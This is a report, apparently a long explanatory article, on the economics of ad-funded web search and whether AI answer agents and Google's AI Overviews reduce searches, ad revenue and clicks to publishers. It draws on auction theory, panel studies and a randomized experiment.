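# Whether AI answer agents can replace ad-funded web search, and what would pay for them

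## How advertising pays for web search, and the argument that answer agents end it

A web search engine finds web pages that match a typed query. The large ones, with Google far ahead of the rest, are free to use and earn their money from advertisers. Many of the websites they link to, from newspapers to a hobbyist's guide to fishing reels, also let people read for free and earn money by selling advertising space on their pages. In this report, a "publisher" is anyone who runs such a site, whatever its size.

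Since about 2023, answer agents have spread as a second way of looking things up. These are programs that answer a question by searching the web, reading pages and summarizing them with links. The best-known example is ChatGPT when it searches the web. Users may never look at a page of search results or open a website, so they may see far fewer ads. But answer agents depend on the same web pages and on an index of them, both of which advertising has paid for until now.

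### One query through a search engine

When someone types "travel insurance for a ski trip" into Google, most of the work behind the reply has already been done. Crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page, have downloaded copies of a large part of the web. In 1998 Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, gave what they believed to be the first detailed public description of such a system, a Stanford prototype with 24 million pages. An indexing program broke each stored page into words and recorded the position and type size of each word. A sorting program then turned the list of words for each page into a list of pages for each word. With this inverted index, the engine can find the pages listed under both "insurance" and "ski" without rereading any of them.

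Far more pages match than anyone will look at, so the engine has to rank them. Brin and Page's method, PageRank, treats a link as a citation. A link counts for more if it comes from a page with a high score of its own, and for less if that page links to many others. For a page A with links from pages T1 to Tn:

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn))

Here C(T) is the number of links going out of page T, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. The score reflects how often a person clicking links at random would land on the page if they occasionally started again somewhere else. Google now uses many more signals to rank pages, but it still crawls, indexes and then ranks them. This process produces the unpaid results, and a click on one of them is called an organic click.

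### The auction for the ad places

A separate process fills the places for ads. Advertisers have told Google in advance which searches they want to appear on and the most they would pay for a click. The highest bid does not automatically win. As Kantak (2020), in *How Google Search ads work*, explained on Google's behalf, the relevance of the ad and the quality of the advertiser's website also count, and the advertiser pays only if someone clicks. A simplified auction captures most of this by multiplying each bid by the expected click rate, the share of people who will probably click the ad if they see it. Take three invented insurers competing for two places:

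| Insurer | Bid per click | Expected click rate | Bid × click rate | Place | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $4.00 | 5% | 20 cents | First | $3.60 |
| Birch | $6.00 | 3% | 18 cents | Second | $3.33 |
| Cedar | $5.00 | 2% | 10 cents | None | – |

Alder wins with the lowest bid because more people click its ad, and it pays less than it bid. Each winner pays the smallest amount that would keep it ahead of the next bidder. Alder has to match Birch's 18 cents per showing, which at a 5% click rate is $3.60 per click. Birch has to match Cedar's 10 cents, which at a 3% click rate is $3.33 per click. Economists call this a generalized second-price auction, and *Search Engine Revenue from Navigational and Brand Advertising* (Gleason, Koeninger and colleagues, 2024) describes search advertising in these terms.

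Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006) showed in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* that honest bidding is not always an advertiser's best strategy under this rule, even though nobody pays their own bid. Suppose a click is worth $4.00 to Alder, and second place draws half as many clicks as first. In first place, Alder gains 40 cents on each of five clicks per hundred searches, or $2.00. If it cuts its bid to $3.00, it drops to second place, where it has only Cedar to beat and pays $2.00 a click. It then gains $2.00 on each of 2.5 clicks, or $5.00. Advertisers therefore have reason to bid less than a click is worth to them, which makes a bid a poor guide to what a customer is worth.

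Advertisers may need more than money to get an ad onto the page. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, one search engine scores every candidate ad and gives the most visible places only to those above a preset quality threshold.

### The click, and the page behind it

If the holidaymaker clicks Alder's ad, Google earns $3.60 from that sponsored click. If they click an unpaid result instead, such as a ski magazine's comparison of policies, Google earns nothing from the click. But the magazine's page carries its own ads, and the magazine earns money from each impression (one showing of one ad) or from clicks.

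Google often sells those ads too. Alphabet, in its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* for 2025, reported $29.8 billion from ads on other companies' sites and apps, most of which it passed on to them. (Alphabet is Google's parent company.)

The holidaymaker may also read a line or two on the results page and click nothing, which is called a zero-click search. Such searches were common long before AI answers. *Only half of Google searches result in a click* (Law Society of Ireland, 2019) gives figures for a sample of 40 million American searches, of which 49.8% ended without a click, 45.3% ended in a click through to the rest of the web and 4.4% ended in a click on an ad.

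### What a search earns

The income from any set of searches breaks down into three factors:

revenue per search = ads shown per search × click rate × cost per click

Cost per click is the average price an advertiser pays for one sponsored click. The ski query shows two ads. With the second position drawing half its usual clicks, the click rates are 5% and 1.5%, an average of 3.25%. The average cost per click is $3.54. Multiplying the number of ads by the average click rate and the average cost per click gives ad revenue of about 23 cents per search.

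The formula is true by definition, so company accounts must fit it. Alphabet reported that in 2025 sponsored clicks rose 6% and cost per click rose 7%, which compound to 13.4%. Its revenue from "Google Search & other" also rose 13.4%, from $198.1 billion to $224.5 billion.

Google does not publish its average revenue per search, but it can be estimated roughly. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to Srinivasan (2025) in *AI, personalization and the future of shopping*. Dividing $224.5 billion in revenue by 5 trillion gives about 4.5 cents per search.

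That average is more likely to be too high than too low. The revenue line includes ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, and "more than 5 trillion" is a minimum from January 2025. Think with Google (2025) repeated it in a review of that year's searches without updating it. An outside estimate of 5.9 trillion, which Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* (2025) attributes to the researcher Rand Fishkin, would lower the average to 3.8 cents. The count has surely grown since, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported the fastest growth in queries for five years in *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace*.

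The older click data allow a rough check on the revenue per search. If 4.4% of searches end in a sponsored click and the average search earns 4.5 cents, advertisers pay about a dollar per click. That is plausible as a worldwide average, though the 4.4% figure is for the US in 2019.

Hardly any searches earn close to the average of 4.5 cents. Kantak wrote that 80% of Google searches over the previous four years had carried no ads at the top of the results, that fewer than 5% had carried four, and that nearly all ads appeared on searches with commercial intent, such as "sneakers" or "plumber". If one search in five earned all the money, those searches would average about 22 cents each.

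The spread within that fifth is also wide. An insurer can pay several dollars for a click because a new customer may pay premiums for years. A question about the causes of the Thirty Years' War might interest a bookseller, but usually nobody bids, so no ads appear and the other two factors do not matter. Advertiser demand can also drop while people keep searching. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, people saw 40% fewer top text ads per search than a year before.

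### How search came to depend on ads, and an early warning

Several early search engines were university projects. They became commercial as the web did, and by 1998, Brin and Page wrote, advertising was already the predominant business model. One engine, OpenText, had reportedly sold top places in the search results themselves. After an uproar, it stopped being a serious competitor. GoTo.com began auctioning clicks in the late 1990s. Google, which Brin and Page founded in 1998, started selling search ads in 2000 and in 2002 began charging each advertiser a price based on the next bid below its own.

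Google's founders argued against ad-funded search in an appendix to the paper describing their prototype. They expected ad-funded engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". The prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, which an engine that sold phone ads would have had trouble justifying to its advertisers. They had also noticed that a major engine did not return a large airline's homepage when someone searched for the airline's name, on which the airline had bought an expensive ad. A better engine would have made the ad unnecessary, and might have lost the income.

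Google says it labels ads clearly and gives advertisers no boost in the unpaid ranking. If so, the airline's homepage will now appear in the unpaid results. The airline may still pay for an ad, because a rival can buy one above its homepage.

Gleason and colleagues used the browsing records of 926 Americans from August to December 2020 to estimate how much Google earns from searches that name a website or brand. These made up about 17% of the panel's Google searches and brought in an estimated 28–36% of Google's search revenue. Some of the ad clicks from these searches would have come for free. They cite an experiment in which eBay stopped advertising on its own name and unpaid clicks replaced 99.5% of the lost traffic. For Edmunds.com, a much smaller brand, unpaid clicks replaced less than half.

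The same appendix contains an early form of the case against ad-funded search. Brin and Page suggested that, from the consumer's point of view, "the better the search engine is, the fewer advertisements will be needed", and that this erodes the business model. But they added that there would always be money from advertisers who had something new to sell or wanted customers to switch. Google's accounts so far support this second point. An answer agent is a harder test of the first, because it can read and compare results for the user as well as find them.

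### The same query through an answer agent

When a holidaymaker asks an answer agent about insurance for a ski trip, the agent typically turns the question into several searches, perhaps one for policies that cover off-piste skiing and another for mountain rescue costs. It sends these to a search index that its maker owns or rents. It then fetches some of the pages, including the ski magazine's comparison, and passes their text to a language model. The model writes a few paragraphs with links to the sources, which the holidaymaker may or may not follow.

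An answer agent still uses the crawling, the index and the ranking, but no person looks at the results page, so the chance of a sponsored click is gone. The program that visits the magazine does not look at banner ads or buy insurance. The agent also adds an inference cost, which is the cost of the computing needed to run a trained AI model on one request.

Google now offers mixtures of the two. It puts a summary, called an AI Overview, above the usual results for some searches. In AI Mode, its conversational search, an AI answer replaces the list of results.

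### The argument in four steps

The case that answer agents will end ad-funded search runs as follows:

1. Answer agents can do the job that people now give to search engines.
2. People who use them see fewer ads, both on results pages and on publishers' websites.
3. Advertising revenue therefore falls, for search engines and for publishers.
4. Someone else must then pay for the index, the model and the pages.

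Each step of the argument can fail separately. Someone who types "instagram" wants the site, not a summary, so agents may take over only some kinds of search. AI answers can also carry ads. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Mode ads reach nearly 30% of queries* (2026) reports a study in which the firm SE Ranking found text ads on 29% of American commercial queries in AI Mode.

Inferring lower revenue from fewer ads needs the most care, because prices can rise as volumes fall. On the outside sites and apps where Google sells ads, impressions fell 7% in 2025, but the price of an impression rose 7% and revenue fell only 2%. Alphabet lists several possible causes for such changes, including advertisers' spending and its own policies, so the fall in impressions does not measure AI's effect. The company does warn investors that it "may monetize differently" with AI Overviews and AI Mode than before,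 which could affect growth and margins.

If the first three steps hold, the fourth is hard to avoid, though the "someone else" could again be the advertiser, paying for ads inside the answers. Shops could pay a commission on sales made through an agent, or users could pay a subscription. AI companies often quote their subscription income as a run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a year and can differ a good deal from what a company earned over a year. Users could also cover the computing cost themselves with a local agent, whose model runs on their own computer or phone. The ski magazine would still need a share of the money, for instance through pay per crawl, in which a website charges an AI company each time the company's program fetches a page.

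### What one user is worth

An invented user who asks 200 questions a month, 40 of them about something to buy, makes these alternatives easier to compare. This is fairly heavy use, since the average American makes 126 Google searches a month, according to Search Engine Land. The commercial share, one in five, matches Kantak's figure for the share of searches that show ads at the top.

At 4.5 cents a search, the example user brings an ad-funded engine about $9 a month, or $108 a year. An American user probably brings in more. The United States accounts for 48% of Alphabet's revenue. If Americans made a fifth of the world's Google searches (an assumption, for lack of a published figure) and the 48% share held for search ads, an American search would bring in about 11 cents on average, and the example user about $22 a month. These figures are revenue, before subtracting the cost of running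 the service and Google's payments to browser makers and phone companies for sending it searches.

Nearly all of the $9 comes from the 40 shopping questions, at about 22 cents each. Google would therefore lose almost no money if the example user took only the other 160 questions, four-fifths of the total, to an answer agent. If only the shopping questions moved, it would lose nearly all of the $9.

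## Which searches an answer agent can take over

Some of the example user's 200 questions suit an answer agent much better than others, and advertisers mostly don't pay for the ones that suit it best. Researchers often sort searches with a scheme that Broder published in 2002, which *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) describes as a benchmark. The scheme separates informational searches, for a fact or an explanation, from navigational searches, for a particular site, and transactional searches, by people who want to get something done. Shopping, local and news searches differ enough from one another to need their own classes. Google does not publish its ad revenue by class, so the amounts have to be inferred.

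### What an agent adds in each class

Searches for an explanation, which carry few ads, are the easiest for an agent to take over. Someone who wants to know why the Thirty Years' War lasted so long would otherwise open several pages and piece the answer together. An agent can do that for them and explain difficult terms on request. Gholami and colleagues recorded the browsing of 308 American Chrome users from May 2025 and classed about two-thirds of their chatbot conversations as informational. Users asked for an explanation in around 60% of those and for a plain fact in only about 4%. A list of links is still better for a reader who wants to choose whom to trust.

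An agent has little to offer someone who only wants to reach a particular site. Gleason and colleagues estimate that searches naming a site or brand bring in roughly a third of Google's search revenue, but Google could still lose some of that revenue to agents. A holidaymaker who chooses Alder's policy after reading the ski magazine may type "alder insurance" into Google and click the ad at the top. If an agent had linked straight to the policy, the holidaymaker would not have made that search.

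It is less clear whether agents can take over shopping searches. Asked for "a quiet dishwasher, 45 cm wide, under $600", an agent can suggest three models and explain its choices, which would take a shopper a dozen open tabs. But the photographs, current price and checkout are on the shops' own pages. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) cites a Salesforce survey of 8,350 shoppers in 21 countries, 39% of whom used AI to discover products or for related tasks. That figure does not measure how many searches they stopped making. Most search ads appear on commercial queries like these, so Google's income depends heavily on whether agents take them over.

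A search for a nearby place depends on where the person is and what is open, and a map shows both at a glance. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model could not answer "lunch spots near me" because it had no access to the user's location. They used the model through a programming interface, and an app that can read the phone's location would not have this problem. An agent may do better than a map on a request with several conditions, such as a dentist who treats children and opens on Saturdays. Searches for local trades carry ads, but a search for the nearest park probably does not.

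Agents are weakest on news, because the pages they read may be out of date, or wrong and not yet corrected. In December 2025 Grossman and colleagues searched for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" hours before the two men boxed. The AI Overview named Paul as the winner. It cited several pages, but only one supported this, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. News searches probably earn little from ads. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected 7,583 results pages with AI Overviews for trending queries, mostly about sports and entertainment, and found search ads on only 2.2% of them. They did not count ads on pages without an AI Overview.

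### Where Google shows AI Overviews

Google says it shows an AI Overview when the summary adds something to the ordinary results and it is highly confident in the summary's quality, so its choices are a rough guide to where it expects AI answers to work. Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries on 7 and 8 December 2025, simulating a phone in Newark, New Jersey, and tested trending queries separately later that month. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries from Virginia between 13 March and 21 April 2026.

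| Queries | Tested | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Complex questions from Reddit | December 2025 | 94.6% |
| Factual questions | December 2025 | 86.2% |
| The same factual questions as keywords | December 2025 | 76.5% |
| Sample of real users' queries | December 2025 | 51.5% |
| Shopping keywords from Amazon | December 2025 | 17.4% |
| Trending queries | December 2025 | 8.1% |
| Trending queries phrased as questions | March–April 2026 | 64.7% |
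| Other trending queries | March–April 2026 | 9.5% |

AI Overviews appeared on 13.7% of results pages in Xu and colleagues' sample of trending queries, and on 51.5% in Grossman and colleagues' sample of real users' queries. The gap has more to do with the samples than with any change at Google, since half of the trending queries were about sports. Any single percentage therefore needs a description of the queries used. Grossman and colleagues regard 51.5% as the most representative of their figures. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* puts the share much lower, at about a fifth.

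A query's phrasing can matter more than its subject in determining whether it produces an AI Overview. Only 7.5% of Xu and colleagues' trending queries about politics produced one, compared with 93.8% of Grossman and colleagues' queries asking what a named American politician was known for.

Google has also been showing AI Overviews for a wider range of searches. UCLA Anderson Review reports figures from Semrush, a search marketing firm that tracked more than 10 million keywords during 2025. In January, 91.3% of the queries that produced an AI Overview were informational and 0.84% were navigational, meaning the user was looking for a particular site. By October, these shares were 57.1% and 10.33%. The increase in navigational searches with an AI Overview doesn't show that users wanted one.

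### Whether the cited pages support the answer

Xu and colleagues broke 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and used another company's language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to compare each claim with the pages that the overview cited. Human checkers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims. None of the cited pages mentioned another 7.0%. A cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted with each other on the remaining 1.4%.

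The 11% failure rate is probably too high. The researchers did not collect text from Facebook, YouTube and similar platforms, and more than half of the claims marked as contradicted or unmentioned came from overviews that cited such pages. If those pages supported all of these claims, the failure rate would be 5.3%. Weather forecasts had also changed by the time the researchers fetched the pages, which largely explains why only 48% of claims in the climate category passed. In health, 95% passed.

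An AI Overview contained about 13 claims on average, so even the lower rate means roughly two unsupported claims for every three overviews. A reader would have to open the cited pages to find them.

An AI Overview can accurately repeat a false claim from a cited page, and a claim that no cited page mentions may still be correct. Neither research team checked the answers against known correct ones, so these figures do not measure how often AI Overviews are right. They also apply only to AI Overviews, which Google generates for huge numbers of searches with a fairly small model. An agent that spends several minutes on a question may do better or worse.

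### Different sources, and different again the next time

AI Overviews draw on rather different pages from the ordinary results beneath them. Grossman and colleagues compared the two lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages the lists share divided by the number of distinct pages across both. It averaged 0.18, or roughly three shared pages when each list has about nine links. The overlap was smallest for shopping keywords, at 0.08, so a shop that ranks well in ordinary search cannot count on a place in the AI answer.

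A low overlap with Google's ordinary results does not mean the AI Overviews' sources are bad. Google's ordinary results overlapped less with Bing's (0.14) than with the AI Overviews' sources (0.23), on a measure that gives more weight to the top of each list.

Xu and colleagues tried to judge quality directly, using published credibility ratings of websites on a scale from 0 to 1. Sources in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, while all the links on the first page of results averaged 0.62. Much of the gap comes from social platforms, which supplied half of the first-page links and only 14% of the overviews' sources. But people do not read every link, and the top result alone scored 0.78, against 0.74 for the AI Overviews on the same queries. The overview therefore offers more credible sources to people who scroll down to the Facebook posts, but not to those who usually open the first result or two.

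Answers also vary when the question stays the same. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same moment, from the same place and type of device. The two sets of ordinary results had a Jaccard similarity of 0.78, which for lists of ten means nearly nine links in common. The similarity was 0.66 for AI Overviews' sources, or about eight in ten, and 0.46 for Gemini's, or about six. Changing "what is" to "what's", or adding a question mark, reduced the overlap in AI Overviews' sources by 29% compared with a plain repeat, and in ordinary results by 14%. When the sources changed more, the wording of the answer tended to change more too.

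If an answer agent uses different pages each time, that matters little to someone who wants the Thirty Years' War explained, since many pages explain it well, but it matters more to someone choosing insurance, who may get a different shortlist the next day.

### Whether people who adopt a chatbot search less

A chatbot might take over questions that people would have typed into Google, or it might give them new things to look up. Panel studies test this by recording the same households' browsing before and after they start using a chatbot. Because people search less at Christmas whether or not they use a chatbot, the researchers compare new users with households that start later.

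Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, followed 2,041 American desktop users who took up ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Google's Bard between December 2022 and December 2023. They dated adoption from the first of three consecutive weeks of use. Searches rose briefly after adoption, then returned to normal. From week 20 onwards, adopters made 7.1 fewer searches a week than expected, a drop of 21.7% from their earlier average. Most chatbots of that period could not search the web, so they were not yet answer agents.

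Searches containing a question word fell by a third. Searches for a site's name alone fell by an estimated 30%, but people made so few of them that the margin of error runs from a fall of about 70% to a rise of 9%. Padilla and colleagues therefore found no significant fall, which UCLA Anderson Review reports too confidently as these searches holding steady. It is reasonable to expect people to keep using Google to reach sites, but this study hardly tests that. The number of search ads that adopters saw did not fall significantly either, which would fit a loss of mostly ad-free questions.

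Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, repeated the exercise with American desktop data from October 2024 to July 2025, when ChatGPT could search the web. Among 1,008 households that took up ChatGPT, weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose at first, but by weeks 20 to 30 they had fallen by about 39% of the earlier average. Shi and colleagues do not treat this much larger fall as caused by ChatGPT, because households choose when to start using it. Someone looking for a job, for example, may start using ChatGPT and search heavily in the same month, then do less of both after finding one.

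They therefore also studied a change whose timing users did not choose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. The researchers compared 945 households that had already been using ChatGPT without an account with 429 that used Gemini and had never used ChatGPT. On average, conventional searching did not change detectably. It fell by 3.7 searches a week, or 36%, among households that had made fewer than about 18 a week, but did not fall detectably among heavier searchers.

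The result for light searchers is the best evidence that access to an answer agent, rather than a change in people's needs, reduces searching. However, recorded ChatGPT use in this group rose by only about one session every nine weeks, far too little to replace 3.7 searches a week. The mismatch may arise because the records miss most conversations by people without an account, but the 36% figure should be treated with caution until someone repeats the result.

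The same study offers weak evidence about which searches moved. After the February change, visits from search engines to online tools fell by an estimated 46%, and visits to brands' shopping sites by 27%. Visits to social media showed no clear change. An agent can do a calculation or answer a question about a phone, but it cannot replace watching a video on YouTube. The two declines are barely significant even by a lenient standard, and both estimates shrink under another method. If the fall in visits to brands' sites is real, agents are already taking over some searches that advertisers value.

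Gholami and colleagues found a short-lived rise in searching among 4,394 people who adopted a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024, and suggest that chatbots can complement search. This is quite compatible with the later fall that Padilla and colleagues found, because Gholami and colleagues followed people for only 12 weeks after adoption, and Padilla and colleagues saw no clear fall until week 20. In Gholami and colleagues' newer Chrome panel, only about 8% of chatbot users' browsing sessions involved a chatbot, and most of those also involved a search engine.

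### Totals, and Gartner's forecast

Comparisons of total search volume don't show which searches an answer agent can take over. In November 2026, OpenAI's Adam Fry claimed that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" had reached about one-fifth of Google's volume (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026) explains that OpenAI counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and adds that traffic data don't match OpenAI's comparison. OpenAI did not explain how it made the comparison, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

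If OpenAI took Google's volume to be 5 trillion searches a year, one-fifth of that is a trillion, or about 70 questions a month for each of the 1.2 billion active users OpenAI reports. That is a lot for an average that includes occasional users. Even if the claim is accurate, Google did not necessarily lose those questions, because people may never have typed many of them into a search engine.

Gartner (2024), a research and consulting firm, forecast in February of that year that "by 2026, traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" because of chatbots and other virtual agents. TheWrap's *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?* called the forecast aggressive at the time, since Microsoft's Bing had gained hardly any market share in 2023 despite its chatbot.

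The forecast that search volume would fall by a quarter was wrong. Google's queries grew in 2026 at their fastest pace in five years, and Google handles such a large share of searches that the total cannot have fallen that much while its own volume rose.

The panel studies are compatible with this growth. In July 2025, no more than about 8% of the households in Shi and colleagues' data used ChatGPT. If those households had searched about as much as the others and each had then cut its searches by 39%, total searches would have fallen by only about 3%, which ordinary growth could easily offset. ChatGPT has many more users now, so the same cut per household would be much easier to see in the total, unless people are also finding new reasons to use Google.

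### A new agent, or a changed search engine

Search Engine Journal objected that Gartner's forecast assumed search engines would stay as they were, and that assumption turned out to be the forecast's main weakness. Google began answering questions itself, and its users changed their habits too. UCLA Anderson Review cites data from the research firm Datos showing that queries of six to nine words were growing fastest, as if people were writing to a chatbot.

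Gartner's forecast was about queries that leave search engines for "substitute answer engines", and it advised marketers on that basis. It therefore doesn't cover questions that people type into Google and Google's own model answers. Counting only searches that return a plain list of links would not make the forecast correct, even though that number may well have fallen by more than a quarter if about half of real users' queries now produce an AI Overview.

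The boundary between search engines and answer agents is also blurring from the agents' side. Shi and colleagues note that in August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

The holidaymaker may find an answer about ski insurance equally useful whether it comes from ChatGPT or Google's AI Mode. But Google loses the chance to show an ad if the question goes to ChatGPT, whereas with AI Mode it still has the user and the insurers' bids, and can decide where on the page to put the ads. The ski magazine may lose its visitor in both cases.

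## How summaries and page-reading agents reduce visits to websites and views of their ads

The ski magazine loses a visitor to an AI summary only if that person would otherwise have opened its page. One way to test this is to take searches for which Google wrote a summary and hide it from some people at random. This is better than comparing searches with and without summaries, because Google decides which searches get one, and people might click less on those anyway.

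### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, did this with a Chrome extension they had built. They recruited Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and accepted only those who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 entered the experiment.

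The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google unchanged. The extension removed every AI Overview for another 374 people and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The remaining 295 got AI Mode whenever they searched. The researchers followed each person for two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026.

Because the extension recorded when Google had produced an AI Overview, even if the user never saw it, the researchers could compare the same kind of search in the first two groups. They revised their estimates slightly in June 2026, and PPC Land reports the newer ones:

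| Searches for which Google produced an AI Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches without an organic click | 73% | 54% |

Agarwal and Sen found that AI Overviews reduced organic clicks by 39.8% and increased zero-click searches by 34.5%. They count a search as zero-click if it leads to no organic click, even if the user clicks an ad. Some older accounts give 38% and 33%, which come from the April draft of their paper.

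Hiding AI Overviews increased clicks from 0.37 to 0.62, a rise of about 68%. Measured from 0.62, the same difference is a fall of about 40%, so the result does not mean that showing AI Overviews removes two-thirds of clicks.

The 40% also applies only to searches with an AI Overview, which were about 41% of all searches. On the other searches, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. Averaged over all searches, the loss is 41% of 0.25, or about 0.10 clicks per search. The control group made 0.53 organic clicks per search, so without AI Overviews it would have made about 0.63. The loss is therefore roughly 16% of all organic clicks.

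Ad clicks did not measurably change. However, people clicked only about two ads per hundred affected searches, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on Google's own ad income.

The participants did not seem to miss the summaries. More than 95% of people in the first two groups said they had noticed no change in Google or weren't sure. Both groups rated their satisfaction at around 4 out of 5, and their ratings for quality of information and ease of finding it were also nearly identical. Agarwal told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that a small saving of time on each search might not show up in such a survey, and that people may not remember a slight convenience two weeks later.

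The effect doesn't seem to depend on who was in which group. After the two weeks, the researchers swapped the groups, and about 60% of participants kept the extension installed. Clicks again rose for the people whose AI Overviews were now hidden.

Everyone in the experiment used a desktop computer, so its results are weaker evidence about phones. A phone has room for fewer results below the summary, so the loss of clicks could be larger there. The participants were also paid volunteers who spend time on research websites, and they may search differently from other people.

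### Where the lost clicks came from

More than 87% of the AI Overviews appeared at the very top of the page, and these accounted for almost the whole effect. Hiding them raised clicks by 88%, so showing them had cut clicks by about 47%. In the April draft, people made 0.68 clicks per search with an AI Overview further down the page and 0.69 without it.

Moving every AI Overview down the page would not necessarily restore the lost clicks. Google chose the positions, and it may put a summary at the top when it expects the summary to answer the question fully. Researchers would have to vary the position at random to separate its effect from that of the type of question.

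The highest-ranked pages lost the most clicks. With an AI Overview at the top, the first organic result received 0.12 clicks per search, compared with 0.23 when the extension hid the summary. A publisher that ranks first for "ski insurance comparison" could therefore lose about half of its clicks from that search while keeping its rank. PPC Land also reports a fairly close estimate from Ahrefs, a search marketing firm, which put the loss for top-ranking pages at 58% in February 2026 but did not run an experiment to rule out other causes.

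Informational searches made up 71% of the sample, and hiding the AI Overview on these added 0.26 clicks per search. Hiding it had no clear effect on navigational or transactional searches, but the sample included far fewer of these.

### The group that got AI Mode

People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, about 32% fewer than the control group's 0.53. This probably understates the difference, because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search. Someone who asked a question and three follow-ups, then opened one page, would have one click for one search, while the same questions on ordinary Google might have counted as four searches.

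Many participants disliked AI Mode enough to uninstall the extension or install another one that forced Google to show plain web results. Those who stayed rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower on a five-point scale than the control group did, and those who left would probably have rated it even lower.

These departures undo the random assignment, so Agarwal and Sen treat the AI Mode results as exploratory. The participants also did not choose AI Mode themselves. People who do choose it may be much happier with it, and may click either more or less than people assigned to it.

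### What a browsing panel adds

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, studied a more representative group a year earlier, without changing what they saw. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the recorded browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They visited Google results pages 91,121 times, covering 68,879 distinct queries. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview.

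People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often after a page with an AI Overview (26% against 16%). The differences remained when Chapekis and colleagues allowed for the length of the query, whether it was a question, and how often each person tended to click, but they do not claim that AI Overviews caused the differences, since the two sets of searches could differ in ways they did not measure.

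Agarwal and Sen's data suggest that the searches on which Google shows AI Overviews would otherwise have led to almost as many clicks as the rest. In the April draft, people whose AI Overviews were hidden averaged 0.61 clicks on searches that would have shown one and 0.66 on other searches. A simple comparison within the control group, 0.38 clicks with an AI Overview and 0.63 without, gives a 40% gap, nearly the same as the experiment's estimate. Google dismissed the Pew study for "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land, but the experiment later found an effect of similar size.

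Pew's click rates are much lower overall than the experiment's. When the extension hid the summary, 46% of affected searches led to an organic click, compared with 15% in Pew's data for pages without a summary. One possible reason is that Chapekis and colleagues did not save the results pages as people saw them. They reran the searches on 10 and 11 April and checked whether the next page each person had visited was among the links. If a page had dropped out of the results since March, a real click on it would have counted as leaving Google for an unrelated site. They also counted repeat visits to the same results page separately.

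Links inside the AI Overviews brought publishers little traffic in either study. Pew's panel clicked one on about 1% of visits to pages with a summary and clicked an ordinary result on about 8%, so cited sources received roughly one click in nine. The comparable figure in Agarwal and Sen's study is about 8% of clicks.

### What happened to Wikipedia

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) followed a website over time, which neither of the previous two studies did. It used Wikipedia's monthly counts of the visitors that search engines send to each article. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of American search in May 2024, but not of German or French search during the study period. This let the researchers compare English articles with German or French articles on the same subjects, before and after the change.

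They matched about 500,000 articles in English and German, and 531,000 in English and French, from December 2023 to December 2024. After the launch, search traffic to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French ones. They estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated a fall of about 15%, a figure that Xu and colleagues and others still cite.

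A fall of 5% is consistent with the experiment's 40%, because most of the visits counted here had nothing to do with AI Overviews. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole fall came from American readers, their visits dropped by about 13%. If AI Overviews cut visits from affected searches by 40%, they would have had to appear on about a third of the searches that once led Americans to Wikipedia. That is plausible for a site people use to look up facts. The share could be lower, because Google also launched AI Overviews in other countries during 2024.

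The estimate's weak point is its assumption that English traffic would otherwise have followed the same trend as German and French traffic. If English speakers took up ChatGPT faster in 2024, ChatGPT caused part of the fall. The estimate also depends a good deal on the comparison language. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gave a fall of 16.5%, but Japanese readers differ more from English ones, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan give this result less weight.

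### How much traffic publishers have lost

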